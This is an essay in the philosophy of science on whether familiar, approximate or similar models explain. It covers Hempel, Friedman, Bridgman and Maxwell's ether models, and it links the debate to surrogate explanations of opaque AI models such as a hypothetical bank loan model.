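# Does familiarity give understanding? The dispute over explaining by familiar, approximate or similar models

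## The question and three claims that are easily confused

Scientific explanations answer "why" questions. Philosophers have long argued over what such an answer must contain and how explaining something relates to understanding it. One recurring view is that people understand something once they can relate it to what they already know well, or to a simpler model that is roughly like it. The standard example is the picture of a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Critics reply that being familiar with something is different from understanding it, and that a likeness explains nothing by itself. The dispute began with explanations in physics and has since returned in computer science, where researchers use simpler models to explain complicated AI models.

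Suppose a bank decides on loans with an opaque computer model, one whose workings people cannot follow even if they can inspect its parts. An analyst collects the model's decisions on 1,000 past applicants and finds a list of three short rules that gives the same decision in 950 cases. One rule refuses anyone from certain postcodes. A refused applicant who reads the list will probably feel that they understand the decision. But the analyst saw only the decisions, not how the model reached them. The model may ignore postcodes and use income, which happens to be low in those districts. What, if anything, makes the list an explanation of the refusal?

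In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo connect this question with the older one. They observe that explaining a machine-learning model often means replacing it with a simpler one, usually without any rigorous guarantee that the two are linked. They compare this practice with a position in the philosophy of science that familiarity gives understanding, and that the thing that explains is an approximation similar to the thing explained, or an idealisation of it. They cite Bas van Fraassen for this position, though his own argument was that a theory can explain a fact without being true. Against it they cite Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) and Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), and they summarise the objection as "being familiar gives no grounds for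 being understood".

That objection applies only to familiarity. Someone could accept it and still hold that a good approximation explains, or that a close likeness does. The position as Mattioli and colleagues describe it conflates these claims, which need to be tested separately.

### What an explanation contains

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim supplied much of the vocabulary. They call the sentence that describes the puzzling phenomenon the explanandum, and the set of sentences that account for it the explanans. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury column drops briefly before rising fast. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks to fill the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The explanans here contains particular conditions, such as the glass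 tube and the hot water, and general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, these conditions and laws entail that the column will fall and then rise.

This is the deductive-nomological model (*nomos* is Greek for law), on which to explain something is to deduce it from laws and conditions. Laws themselves can be explained in the same way. For example, one explains Galileo's law of falling bodies by deducing it from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. Modern discussion of explanation begins with this model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for such an explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must include general laws that the deduction needs. The explanans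 must also be true and, at least in principle, testable by observation or experiment.

The requirement of truth is called factivity. Many philosophers extend it from explanation to understanding, so that nobody could understand the tides through a false theory of them. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans. They rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next, when less favourable evidence came in. They thought we would ordinarily say that such an account had never been correct. Taken strictly, their truth requirement rules out the bank's rule list, because the general statement "the model refuses everyone from these postcodes" is false if even one such applicant got a loan.

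Deduction from true laws may also not be enough for understanding. Friedman allowed that it might be necessary, but complained that the model's defenders had not shown what about an explanation gives understanding. Hempel suggested that the laws and conditions show that the event was to be expected. But a falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm without helping anyone understand it. The familiarity account offers another answer, that an explanation gives understanding by relating the unfamiliar to the familiar. Friedman rejected this too, arguing that people are familiar with many things they do not understand.

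"Understanding" can mean understanding why something happened or understanding a whole subject. Someone who learns that the tumble-dryer is silent because nobody plugged it in has the first kind. Understanding a subject, such as the American Civil War, requires grasping many facts and how they depend on one another. The technical name for this is "objectual understanding" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021). The bank's applicant wants to know why the model refused one loan, while a regulator deciding whether the bank may keep using the model needs the wider grasp. The same list of rules might be enough for one of them but not the other.

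Both achievements differ from the sense of understanding, the feeling that one understands. Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding partly because poor answers can produce this feeling as well as good ones. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, and this distinction made understanding a respectable topic again among philosophers of science. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, also allow that an explanation may leave someone with a false impression of understanding. So the applicant's feeling that the rule list has cleared things up doesn't show that it has.

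### Familiarity, approximation and similarity

Familiarity is a relation between an explanans and a person. Hempel and Oppenheim showed that it is not sufficient for explanation, using the example of the "vital force" by which some biologists tried to account for living things. The metaphor sounds familiar, but those biologists offered no laws of the force's behaviour and no way to test statements about it. Physicists have both for gravitational fields, which are just as invisible. Hempel and Oppenheim also denied that familiarity is necessary. A falling stone is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains its fall, and most people find the basic ideas of relativity much stranger than the phenomena they account for. What counts as familiar also varies between people and periods, which makes familiarity a poor standard for judging an explanation.

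These arguments show that familiarity does not make an explanation correct. Its defenders can still argue that it helps a particular person grasp a correct explanation. A theory of understanding, as opposed to a theory of explanation, might reasonably take that into account.

Approximation is a relation between an explanans and the truth. An approximation is a description that is false but close to the truth, by a stated measure and within a stated range. For example, a forty-term formula that a computer has fitted to old harbour records might give the height of every high tide next year to within five centimetres. The formula is a good approximation, even though nobody at the harbour finds it familiar and it does not describe a second body of water that behaves like the sea. But it does not explain the tides, any more than the barometer explains the storm, so closeness to the truth is not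 sufficient for explanation. Approximation is not necessary either, because a wholly true explanans is not an approximation. The harder question is whether closeness to the truth can substitute for truth in an explanans that has everything else an explanation needs.

It also matters which truth a description is close to, because a description can closely match a model and still be a poor match for what the model is supposed to predict. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to the outputs of neural networks that predict numerical quantities. A simple model could match its network closely yet miss the gains in accuracy that set the network apart from simpler models. In several cases it did worse than a linear model that Eshbaugh had trained directly on the data.

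A related idea is idealisation, the deliberate use of a false assumption in a model, such as molecules without volume. It may or may not lead to approximately true results. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, explains why people accept such assumptions. The full history of an AI model, including its training data and training process, would be a true answer to the question of why it gave a certain output, but no one could take it in. An explanation of the output therefore has to leave out some facts and usually distort others, and each distortion makes it less factive. Räz holds that an explanation must be both graspable and based in fact, and that these demands are in tension. If that is right, insisting strictly on truth can make explanations harder to grasp, a problem Hempel and Oppenheim did not have to consider because they were concerned with the logic of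 explanation and left its psychology aside.

Similarity is a relation between two things in the world. Two copies of one opaque model contain the same numbers, so they are about as similar as two things can be. Neither is familiar to anyone, and neither can be approximately true, because a copy of a model is an object and makes no statement. Nobody would offer one copy as an explanation of the other, so similarity is not sufficient for explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim reached the same conclusion in discussing the logician W. S. Jevons, who held that every explanation consists in pointing out a resemblance between facts, and that one can explain shooting stars simply by showing that they are portions of a comet. They answered that this explains nothing unless one presupposes the laws by which friction produces heat and light. In their view, a resemblance has explanatory value only when one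 assumes a law, at least tacitly.

Their thermometer example suggests that similarity is not necessary either, since the deduction mentions no other object that the thermometer is like. The case is less clear when the explanans is itself a model. Mattioli and colleagues, following the philosopher Juan Durán, hold that some formal link must connect a simple model with the opaque one it is supposed to explain. This link could be similarity or, more strictly, isomorphism, which is an exact match of structure. Without any link, there is no basis for saying that the explanation applies to the opaque model. That seems right, but it doesn't specify in what respect the two models must be similar. The bank's rule list makes similar decisions to the bank's model but may arrive at them quite differently.

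### Simple stand-ins for opaque models

The rule list is a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate an opaque one and offered as an explanation of it. Its fidelity is how often its output matches the original's, here 95 per cent. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI, describes this comparison as a common test. For a surrogate that covers only one decision and cases close to it, researchers measure the agreement on those cases. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reports what the model relies on to produce its output. (Usage varies, and the review files the comparison of outputs under "output faithfulness".) If the bank's model relies on income rather than postcode, the list has high fidelity but low faithfulness, and an applicant who moves to a better postcode on the same income will be refused again. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*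 (2019), by Cynthia Rudin and David Carlson, gives a reason to expect such cases. Variables in real data are often correlated, so a surrogate can make the same predictions as the original from different variables.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, it measures how much more probable one answer was than the other, and how far deleting each sentence in turn shifted that balance. It measures agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores accounts for. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that agreed on an answer often differed over which sentences it depended on. However, none of these models had been fitted to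 imitate another, as a surrogate is. Part of the agreement on answers also came from the models getting the same questions right, and on questions that both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse. The figures are a reason not to infer shared reasons from shared answers, but they do not give a failure rate for rule lists.

A surrogate of doubtful faithfulness may still give a how-possibly explanation, which is an account of how something could come about. A how-actually explanation is an account of how it does come about. Räz illustrates the difference with research on neural networks. Training changes a network's numbers in small steps that reduce its errors, and it could in principle get stuck at a mediocre setting from which every small step makes matters worse. Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of data, this does not happen to certain very simple networks. The proof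 shows how a network could avoid getting stuck, but Räz leaves open whether the far more complex networks in practical use avoid it for the same reason. Similarly, the bank's rule list shows one way a lender could arrive at nearly all of these decisions. The analyst could begin to find out whether the bank's model arrives at them that way by changing an applicant's postcode, leaving the income alone, and running the model again.

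## Gases as colliding billiard balls: whether reduction to the familiar explains

The billiard-ball picture of a gas illustrates the kinetic theory, which holds that a gas consists of an enormous number of molecules in constant motion and that its pressure is the combined effect of their impacts on the container's walls. On the familiarity account, the picture makes the behaviour of a gas intelligible because everyone knows how billiard balls behave. We can check how much that knowledge contributes by deriving the pressure.

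### From moving molecules to pressure

Take a cubic box with sides of length L that holds N molecules, each of mass m. Assume the molecules take up no room, exert no forces on one another and bounce off the walls elastically (without losing energy). No real gas meets these conditions exactly.

One molecule flies towards the right-hand wall. Let vₓ be the part of its velocity that points straight at the wall. The bounce reverses vₓ and leaves the rest of the motion alone, so the molecule's momentum (mass times velocity) in that direction changes from mvₓ to −mvₓ, and the wall receives the difference, 2mvₓ. Before the molecule can hit the same wall again it has to cross the box and come back. That is a distance of 2L, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Force is momentum delivered per unit of time, so on average this molecule pushes on the wall with a force of

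2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.

All the molecules together exert a force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the angle brackets stand for the average over the molecules. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall has an area of L². This gives p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L³, and L³ is the volume V of the box. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of a molecule's speed v is the sum of the squares of its velocities in the three directions of space. Since the molecules move equally in all directions, each direction contributes a third on average. So ⟨vₓ²⟩ = ⟨v²⟩/3, and

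pV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3.

A further assumption is that the average kinetic energy of a molecule, m⟨v²⟩/2, equals 3kT/2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a constant of nature. Substituting this gives pV = NkT, so for a fixed amount of gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. This is the Boyle–Charles law, which experimenters had found without using molecular theory.

For example, one mole of nitrogen is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, which together weigh 28 grams. At 300 K (27 °C) their mean square speed is about 267,000 m²/s², so their root-mean-square speed is about 517 metres per second. Nm⟨v²⟩/3 is then 0.028 × 267,000 ÷ 3, or about 2,490 joules. If the gas fills 24.9 litres (0.0249 cubic metres), its pressure is about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level.

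### The familiarity account in its defenders' words

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the best-known statement of the familiarity account in 1927. He held that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements "so familiar that we accept them as a matter of course", at which point we stop being curious. Friedman and Hempel both quote this passage in order to criticise it, Hempel in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965).

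Bridgman thought that familiar elements explain something to a physicist only if we can predict their behaviour intuitively. Some people might be satisfied to hear that an angry god causes a thunderstorm. A physicist who believed in the god would still object, because nobody knows angry gods well enough to predict when their anger will bring a storm. Bridgman thought the kinetic theory met his condition, since it accounts for the thermal properties of a gas by the ordinary mechanical properties of its molecules.

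The philosopher William Dray came close to the same view in 1957, in a book about explanation in history. He argued that the kinetic theory explains because it lets us think of a gas as little particles striking the sides of their container. He wrote that the theory would not explain the behaviour of gases if a jostling, tightly packed crowd did not explain why the walls of a tent strain and collapse. Dray illustrated his reasoning with a car engine that seizes up after an oil leak. A driver may know for certain that such leaks always lead to a seizure and still not understand why, because he doesn't know the series of events in between. The oil runs out, none of it reaches the cylinder, and the dry piston rubs against the cylinder walls until the hot metal expands and locks. Dray called steps like these "hat-doffing", because we raise our hats to them and ask no questions.

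The derivation of the pressure is step-by-step in this way, which is probably why it satisfies people. But a reader who knew Newton's laws could follow every line of it without ever having seen a billiard table. Real billiard balls also behave differently from the molecules in the derivation. If someone shakes a box of them and puts it down, the balls come to rest within seconds, because each collision turns some of their motion into heat and sound. A gas whose molecules did the same would soon exert no pressure. To use the picture properly, we have to ignore some of what we know about billiard balls, and being familiar with them doesn't help us decide what to ignore.

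### Explaining the familiar by the strange

Like Hempel and Oppenheim, Friedman objects that physicists often explain familiar phenomena by unfamiliar ones. His example is the reflection and refraction of light, which physicists explain by the much less familiar behaviour of electromagnetic waves. Most explanations in modern physics are of this kind, and none of them could explain anything if an explanans had to be familiar. The objection seems to succeed against the claim that familiarity is necessary for explanation.

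Hempel adds that the account wrongly suggests that familiar things need no explanation. Scientists have gone to great lengths to explain the tides, the blue of the sky and the resemblance between parents and children. They have even tried to explain why it is dark at night. In 1826 the German astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that it should not be, on the simple assumptions that the universe is static and endless and that stars of much the same kinds are spread evenly through it. If the space around the earth is divided into concentric shells of equal thickness, a shell twice as far away contains four times as many stars, but each looks a quarter as bright, so we receive the same amount of light from every shell. With no end to the shells, every line of sight would eventually meet the surface of a star. The whole sky would blaze day and night, and the energy reaching the earth would correspond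 to a temperature of more than 10,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 5,500 °C).

Olbers's paradox asks why the sky is dark at night. Hempel answered that the universe is expanding, which greatly weakens the light from very distant stars. Cosmologists now put more weight on the finite age of the universe, because the light from most of those stars has not had time to arrive. Both answers explain a fact that every child knows by the history of the universe, which is hardly familiar to anyone.

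Bridgman admitted that relativity and quantum theory had taken physicists beyond anything familiar, and he called this an explanatory crisis. He advised them to do what a kitten does when its eyes first open, and wait until the new experiences became familiar. Physicists could then use those experiences to explain other things. He could therefore reply that electromagnetic waves do explain reflection, at least to someone who has worked with them for years. But then a theory can explain nothing when it is new and a great deal a generation later, although neither the theory nor the phenomenon has changed. Bridgman accepted this, holding that an explanation is not absolute and that what satisfies one person will not satisfy another.

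Hempel replied that science looks for objective relationships, but that will not persuade someone who denies that explanation is one of them. Kitcher offers a better argument, against van Fraassen, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). Van Fraassen holds that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the person asking determines what sort of fact counts as relevant. Kitcher points out that without some limit on relevance almost any truth could explain any other, since one can always construct a question that makes the first relevant to the second. Bridgman's account faces the same problem, because someone's curiosity about reflection might be satisfied by learning that the mirror was made in Venice. Bridgman could reply that this fact doesn't help anyone predict what mirrors do, but then explanations would be judged by whether they help us predict,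 and familiarity would no longer matter.

### Familiar things that nobody understands

Friedman pointed to household appliances to show that people can be familiar with things they do not understand. Few people who use refrigerators and televisions know why these machines behave as they do. Psychologists have since studied this in experiments.

Friedman is right that we can be familiar with a refrigerator without understanding it, but this does not yet refute the familiarity account, which concerns the unfamiliar thing that we relate to the refrigerator. Suppose a plumber tells a customer that a heat pump is like a refrigerator with its cold side out in the garden. The customer doesn't understand refrigerators but has probably learned something about why the house gets warm. Friedman cannot object that the customer doesn't understand refrigerators, because he argues in the same paper that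 a good explanation may start from something nobody understands.

Familiarity is not sufficient for explanation if, as in the case of the vital force, somebody can relate a puzzling thing to a familiar idea and explain nothing. Hempel gives other examples, including an account of telepathy on which human minds are separate at the conscious level but share a common subconscious, like islands joined by land under the sea. The image is easy to grasp, but it gives no reason to expect telepathy and doesn't indicate when it would occur. In such cases, Hempel writes, "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". Bridgman could agree, because the image fails his test of prediction as clearly as the angry god does.

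Another of Hempel's cases is harder for Bridgman to accommodate. According to a common stereotype, intellectuals are emotionally less stable than other people, so many would have expected better-educated American soldiers in the Second World War to show more symptoms of neurosis than less-educated ones. Researchers found the opposite. Explaining an educated soldier's breakdown by the stereotype would relate it to a familiar idea that does yield predictions, but the explanation would still be false.

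The familiarity account also has trouble with the direction of explanation. Kitcher recalls an example that Sylvain Bromberger used against Hempel's own deductive model. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light, and the deduction explains the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. The familiarity account has the same problem as the deductive model, since poles and shadows are about equally familiar. Dray, who used shadows as an example himself, could answer that his series of events runs only one way, from the sun past the pole to the ground. That is a good answer, but it relies on the order of causes and effects and would work just as well if the events were unfamiliar.

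### Starting from what we already understand

Some philosophers reject the familiarity requirement but keep a related one. Michael Scriven held that each person has a "realm of understanding", made up of everything that person already understands, and that an explanation relates the puzzling thing to something within it. This avoids the refrigerator problem, because a familiar machine that I don't understand lies outside my realm. It also allows a physicist to explain light by electromagnetic waves, if the physicist understands them.

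Friedman answers that many scientific explanations end in facts that nobody understands, in the sense that nobody knows why they hold. Physicists explain a great deal by the behaviour of fundamental particles. If nothing deeper accounts for that behaviour, it is a brute fact, but it explains other things just as well. So the explanans need not be understood beforehand, as Scriven requires, or familiar, as the familiarity account requires.

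Hempel thought that Scriven's remarks were relevant to the psychology of explanation but not to its logic. Friedman thought Hempel drew this distinction too quickly. Understanding is psychological, he argued, but it need not therefore vary from person to person. Rational belief is psychological too, yet if certain evidence makes it rational for one person to believe something, it presumably does so for everyone. Friedman wanted a notion of understanding that is objective in this way.

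That is also why he rejected the theory of Stephen Toulmin, who held that scientists in every period treat certain kinds of behaviour as natural and in no need of explanation. Toulmin called these "ideals of natural order". An Aristotelian would ask what keeps a cart moving, while a follower of Newton regards steady motion in a straight line as natural and asks only why the cart slows down. On this theory, explaining an odd event means showing how it fits the ideals of the time. N. R. Hanson described how a theory can become such an ideal. Scientists first treat it as a "black box" that merely gives the right numbers. It becomes a "grey box" as its predictions succeed. Once it has connected several fields of research, scientists come to regard it as a "glass box" and a model of what understanding is.

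Friedman grants that the history of science gives this view considerable support, and that its defenders do not think the choice of ideals is arbitrary, since predictive success can justify replacing one with another. But he sees no reason except prejudice for calling some phenomena more natural or self-explanatory than others, and he wants a sense of "understanding" in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it. He may be asking for too much, since Hanson described how scientists' standards in fact change, and Friedman's wish for a fixed standard does not show that there is one. Friedman partly concedes this when he says that Toulmin's approach may turn out to be the best available, though only after philosophers have tried everything else.

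Scriven's requirement has an old argument behind it, that science explains nothing because it only replaces one puzzle with another. Dray replied that we ask one question at a time. The expansion of hot metal can explain why an engine seized even if the mechanic has no idea why hot metal expands. Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, thinks philosophers have dismissed the old argument too easily. He agrees with Friedman that an explanans can be unfamiliar, and gives quantum mechanics as an example. But he thinks we must still grasp what its basic terms mean, which he calls semantic understanding, and that a theory whose terms we only half grasp is at best a partial explanation.

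Shaffer presents this as a criticism of Friedman, but the two positions are compatible. Friedman denies that we must know why the basic facts hold, and Shaffer insists that we must know what a theory claims in order to understand something by means of it. A student can know what it means for molecules to obey the laws of mechanics without knowing why they do.

### Friedman's alternative: fewer independent laws

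Friedman also found Dray's kind of reply to the old argument unsatisfactory. He thought that if science replaces one puzzling fact with another, a critic may fairly ask how our understanding has grown. He begins his answer by arguing that if the kinetic theory yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, it would add nothing to our understanding, because we would have exchanged one brute fact for another.

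But the kinetic theory yields other laws too. One is Graham's law, that light gases diffuse faster than heavy ones. At a given temperature all molecules have the same average kinetic energy. An oxygen molecule has sixteen times the mass of a hydrogen molecule, so it typically moves a quarter as fast, and oxygen leaks through a tiny hole at a quarter of the rate. The theory also yields the heat capacities of some gases. The molecules in a mole of helium have a total kinetic energy of 3NkT/2, so warming the gas by one degree in a closed container should take about 12.5 joules, and measurements agree. The same laws of mechanics, together with the law of gravitation, yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Scientists now have to accept only a few facts instead of many separate ones. Friedman holds that this reduction is the essence of scientific explanation,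 and that it increases our understanding of the world as a whole even if the remaining facts are unfamiliar.

Making this precise requires a way of counting laws. Anyone can join the Boyle–Charles law and Kepler's laws with an "and" and call the result a single law. Being able to split the result into several laws doesn't show that it isn't a single law, because one can split any law in a similar way. For example, Newton's laws are logically equivalent to Galileo's law plus the statement "if Galileo's law holds, so do Newton's". Friedman therefore counts only laws that are independently acceptable. One law is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the second. Measurements on gases can justify the Boyle–Charles law without justifying anything about planets. But the only reason to accept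 "if Galileo's law holds, so do Newton's" may be that it follows from Newton's laws.

Friedman calls a law atomic if it is not equivalent to a set of laws that are each acceptable independently of it. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, show that his basic definition then comes to the following. A law X explains a law Y if and only if:

- X entails Y;
- Y is acceptable independently of X;
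- X is atomic; and
- X has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of X and of each other.

Friedman intended the laws of mechanics to pass this test. The conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law and Kepler's laws fails because it is not atomic. That is the right result, since nobody thinks that "A and B" explains A.

Kitcher published a counterexample to Friedman's definition in 1976. When a gas expands without taking in heat, its pressure falls as its volume grows. Physicists explain the law governing this adiabatic expansion by combining the Boyle–Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy. Each law has separate evidence, so their conjunction is not atomic, and on Friedman's definition it cannot explain anything. Roche and Sober think the objection is decisive against the definition but not against the idea behind it. They propose a stricter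 kind of entailment, in which every term in the explanans must be needed for the conclusion. "A and B" does not entail A in this sense, because B is not needed. This lets them drop the demand for atomic laws and accept the gas explanation.

They then raise an objection they consider more serious. In their example, two groups of scientists accept the same theory and the same laws about gases and planets. The first group has tested each law separately, while the second has strong evidence for the theory and accepts the laws only because they follow from it. By Friedman's definition, the theory explains the laws only for the first group. But whether one law explains another should not depend on who has gathered which evidence, and Friedman himself requires explanations to be objective.

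Roche and Sober show that no general law would be atomic if, to avoid this, the definition also counted evidence that scientists could have but don't. "All gases expand when heated" is equivalent to "all gases in metal containers do" plus "all gases not in metal containers do", and there could be evidence for either half alone. On this reading of the definition, no general law explains anything.

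Shaffer argues that unification need not bring understanding. A community that attributed everything to a single inscrutable power would have very few basic facts to accept, yet would understand nothing. Kitcher nevertheless continued to defend a different form of unification, which counts patterns of argument instead of laws. On his version, a theory unifies well if scientists can derive many conclusions by repeatedly using a few strict patterns. Shaffer objects that Kitcher never defined how strict a pattern must be, so it is unclear whether Kitcher's account excludes the inscrutable power.

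### If unification fails

The case against familiarity rests on judgements about examples, not on unification. One such judgement is that electromagnetic waves explain reflection, and another is that a shared subconscious does not explain telepathy. Most people can be more confident of these judgements than of any general theory of explanation, so the case stands even if Friedman's definition fails.

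His account of how a strange theory gives understanding would be lost. Friedman thought a theory of explanation should cover most of the accepted cases, be objective, and connect explanation with understanding. He thought the familiarity account did not cover enough of these cases, but he credited it with an honest attempt to connect explanation with understanding, which Hempel had largely avoided. A defender could argue that a flawed account of understanding is better than none.

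Wesley Salmon distinguished two basic concepts of explanation. On the inferential concept, which he associated with Hempel, one explains something by deriving it. On the causal concept, which he associated with Scriven, one explains it by citing its causes. The causal concept suits the gas well, because the molecules' impacts produce the force on the wall whether or not anyone is familiar with billiards. It also gives the right answer about the flagpole. And it covers cases in which nothing is unified, such as Roche and Sober's example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red, where the correct explanation cites two unrelated causes. The causal concept is less obviously suited to explaining one law by another. Salmon's most appealing examples of the inferential concept, including Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws, are of that kind.

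Familiarity can still help people grasp what a theory claims, which is the kind of understanding that Shaffer requires. A student who imagines billiard balls will quickly see what an impact is and why more molecules in the same box mean more pressure. The same picture can also mislead. If the nitrogen in the 24.9-litre box is replaced with the same number of helium molecules at the same temperature, the pressure stays at 100 kPa. A student relying on billiard balls might well expect it to drop, because a helium molecule has only a seventh of the mass. But helium molecules also move about 2.6 times as fast. Each impact therefore delivers less momentum, by a factor of about 2.6, and impacts are more frequent by the same factor.

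## Mechanical models of the ether and the strangeness of quantum theory: whether understanding needs models we can handle

Many nineteenth-century physicists used mechanical models to picture the ether, a medium that they thought filled all space and carried light as air carries sound. Unlike billiard-ball models, these models represented something that does not exist. Yet one of them helped to produce a theory that physicists still use, and some of these physicists held that nobody could understand electricity and magnetism without such a model.

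### Maxwell's cells and idle wheels

James Clerk Maxwell set out the model in *On Physical Lines of Force*, which he published in parts in 1861 and 1862. Iron filings around a magnet settle along curves called lines of force. Maxwell imagined the space around the magnet as full of tiny cells, or vortices, each spinning about the line of force that passes through it, and spinning faster where the magnetism is stronger. A spinning cell bulges around its middle and shortens along its axis. A row of cells along a line of force therefore pulls its ends together and pushes the neighbouring rows away. This explained mechanically why opposite poles attract and like poles repel.

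Cells that spin in the same direction would rub where they touch, because their facing surfaces move opposite ways. Maxwell prevented this by putting a layer of small round particles between his cells, much as engineers put an idle wheel between two gears that have to turn the same way. Suppose two neighbouring cells both spin anticlockwise. At the particle between them, the left-hand cell's surface moves up and the right-hand cell's surface moves down. If both surfaces move at 10 units of speed, the particle spins on the spot. If the left one moves at 10 and the right one at 6, the particle also travels upwards at half the difference, which is 2. Maxwell identified this travel of the particles with an electric current. The strength of the current depends on how the magnetism varies from one cell to the next, which agrees with the law that André-Marie Ampère had found for currents and magnets.

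The model also reproduced an effect Michael Faraday had discovered, that starting a current in one wire causes a brief current in the opposite direction in a wire beside it. When the particles in the first wire begin to move to the right, they drag the near edges of the adjoining cells to the right, so the far edges of those cells move left. The next layer of particles, in the second wire, lies between these spinning cells and others that are still at rest, so it rolls to the left, and this motion is the induced current. Because the second wire resists their motion, the rolling particles set the cells beyond them spinning too. Once the cells on both sides spin equally fast, the particles only turn on the spot and the current stops.

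Maxwell then considered insulators, where the particles cannot pass from cell to cell. He supposed that an electric force pushes them a little way and distorts the cells, which are elastic and spring back when the force ends. Because the particles move as they shift, Maxwell counted the shift as a brief current, which physicists now call the displacement current. An elastic medium that has mass can also carry waves. Using electrical measurements by Rudolf Kohlrausch and Wilhelm Weber, Maxwell calculated the speed of waves in his medium at about 310,700 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 314,900 (the modern value is 299,792). Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism.

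Historians disagree about how Maxwell came to introduce the displacement current. Nappo (2021), in *The Double Nature of Maxwell's Physical Analogies*, argues that Maxwell's analogies illustrated his equations and also gave him fallible but fairly strong arguments from a familiar field to an unfamiliar one.

Maxwell admitted that the rolling particles were awkward and did not claim that nature contained them. By 1865 he had derived his equations without the cells or the particles, though he still believed in an ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect that the earth's motion through the ether should have on the speed of light, and found none. Albert Einstein called the ether superfluous in 1905. Physicists eventually gave it up and kept Maxwell's equations.

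William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought that Maxwell had given up mechanical models too soon. He told an audience in Baltimore in 1884, "If I can make a mechanical model I can understand it." Without a model "all the way through" he could not understand, so he could not accept Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although he firmly believed that some electromagnetic theory of light was true. He wanted to explain light by ordinary dynamics, without bringing in things that physicists understood even less. Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model* gives the passage from a listener's shorthand notes. Kelvin left it out when he published the lectures twenty years later.

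Kelvin's test requires a physicist to be able to build a model, which is more than finding an idea familiar. But a physicist can build a model of something without finding out how it works. In *Duhem on Maxwell*, Ariew and Barker (1986) describe Kelvin's model of an ether proposed by James MacCullagh, which used springs, axles and gyrostats (spinning wheels mounted in frames). Kelvin meant it to show only that an ether with those properties was consistent with Newton's mechanics, and he did not suggest that space contained springs, so the model is a how-possibly explanation. Maxwell and his followers, by contrast, thought that vortices in a fluid might really exist, so they were at least attempting a how-actually explanation.

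### Duhem's attack and Campbell's reply

Pierre Duhem wanted to derive all of physics from thermodynamics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, and he had little patience with mechanical models. He blamed them on the English mind, which he thought ample but shallow, while he thought the French mind deep but narrow. *Duhem esprit anglais esprit continental* (2013) recounts his example from electrostatics. A physicist in the tradition of Poisson or Gauss deduces the forces between charged bodies by strict logic from abstract definitions, while an English physicist imagines elastic strings glued to the bodies and pulling them together. Dugas (1937), in *Physical method according to Duhem*, recalls Duhem's scorn for an 1889 book on electricity by Oliver Lodge. Duhem had expected the orderly home of reason, but the book was so full of pulleys and drums that he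 felt he had walked into a factory.

Duhem had an argument behind the national stereotypes. He held that a theory can explain only if it reveals what matter really is, which is a metaphysical question that physicists will never agree on. A physical theory should therefore classify laws and leave explanation alone. He thought the English did neither, because their models served to please the imagination. Ariew and Barker show that he objected most to their willingness to use several incompatible models for the same law. He admitted that pure logic does not forbid this, but he believed that physical theories were moving towards a single natural classification. Only their history could reveal the direction, just as one has to follow a ball's flight to guess where it will land. He complained that no well-observed phenomenon had required the displacement current, and that Maxwell had shown incredible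 rashness in introducing it. Pierre Curie wrote back that it would be good if French physicists showed some of that rashness.

Curie had the stronger case about method, since Heinrich Hertz had by then produced the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell's theory implied. But Duhem's complaint about incompatible models counts against Kelvin's test. Bokulich, in *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy*, discusses how both physicists compared electromagnetism with the motion of fluids. According to a history of the theory on Superphysics, Hermann von Helmholtz likened magnetism to the flow of a fluid and electric currents to the whirls in it. Maxwell's model reverses this, treating magnetism as the whirls and current as the flow. Either comparison works, because the same equations connect flows with whirls and currents with magnetism. Someone who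 could build both models would pass Kelvin's test with each, although the models cannot both be right about what a current is.

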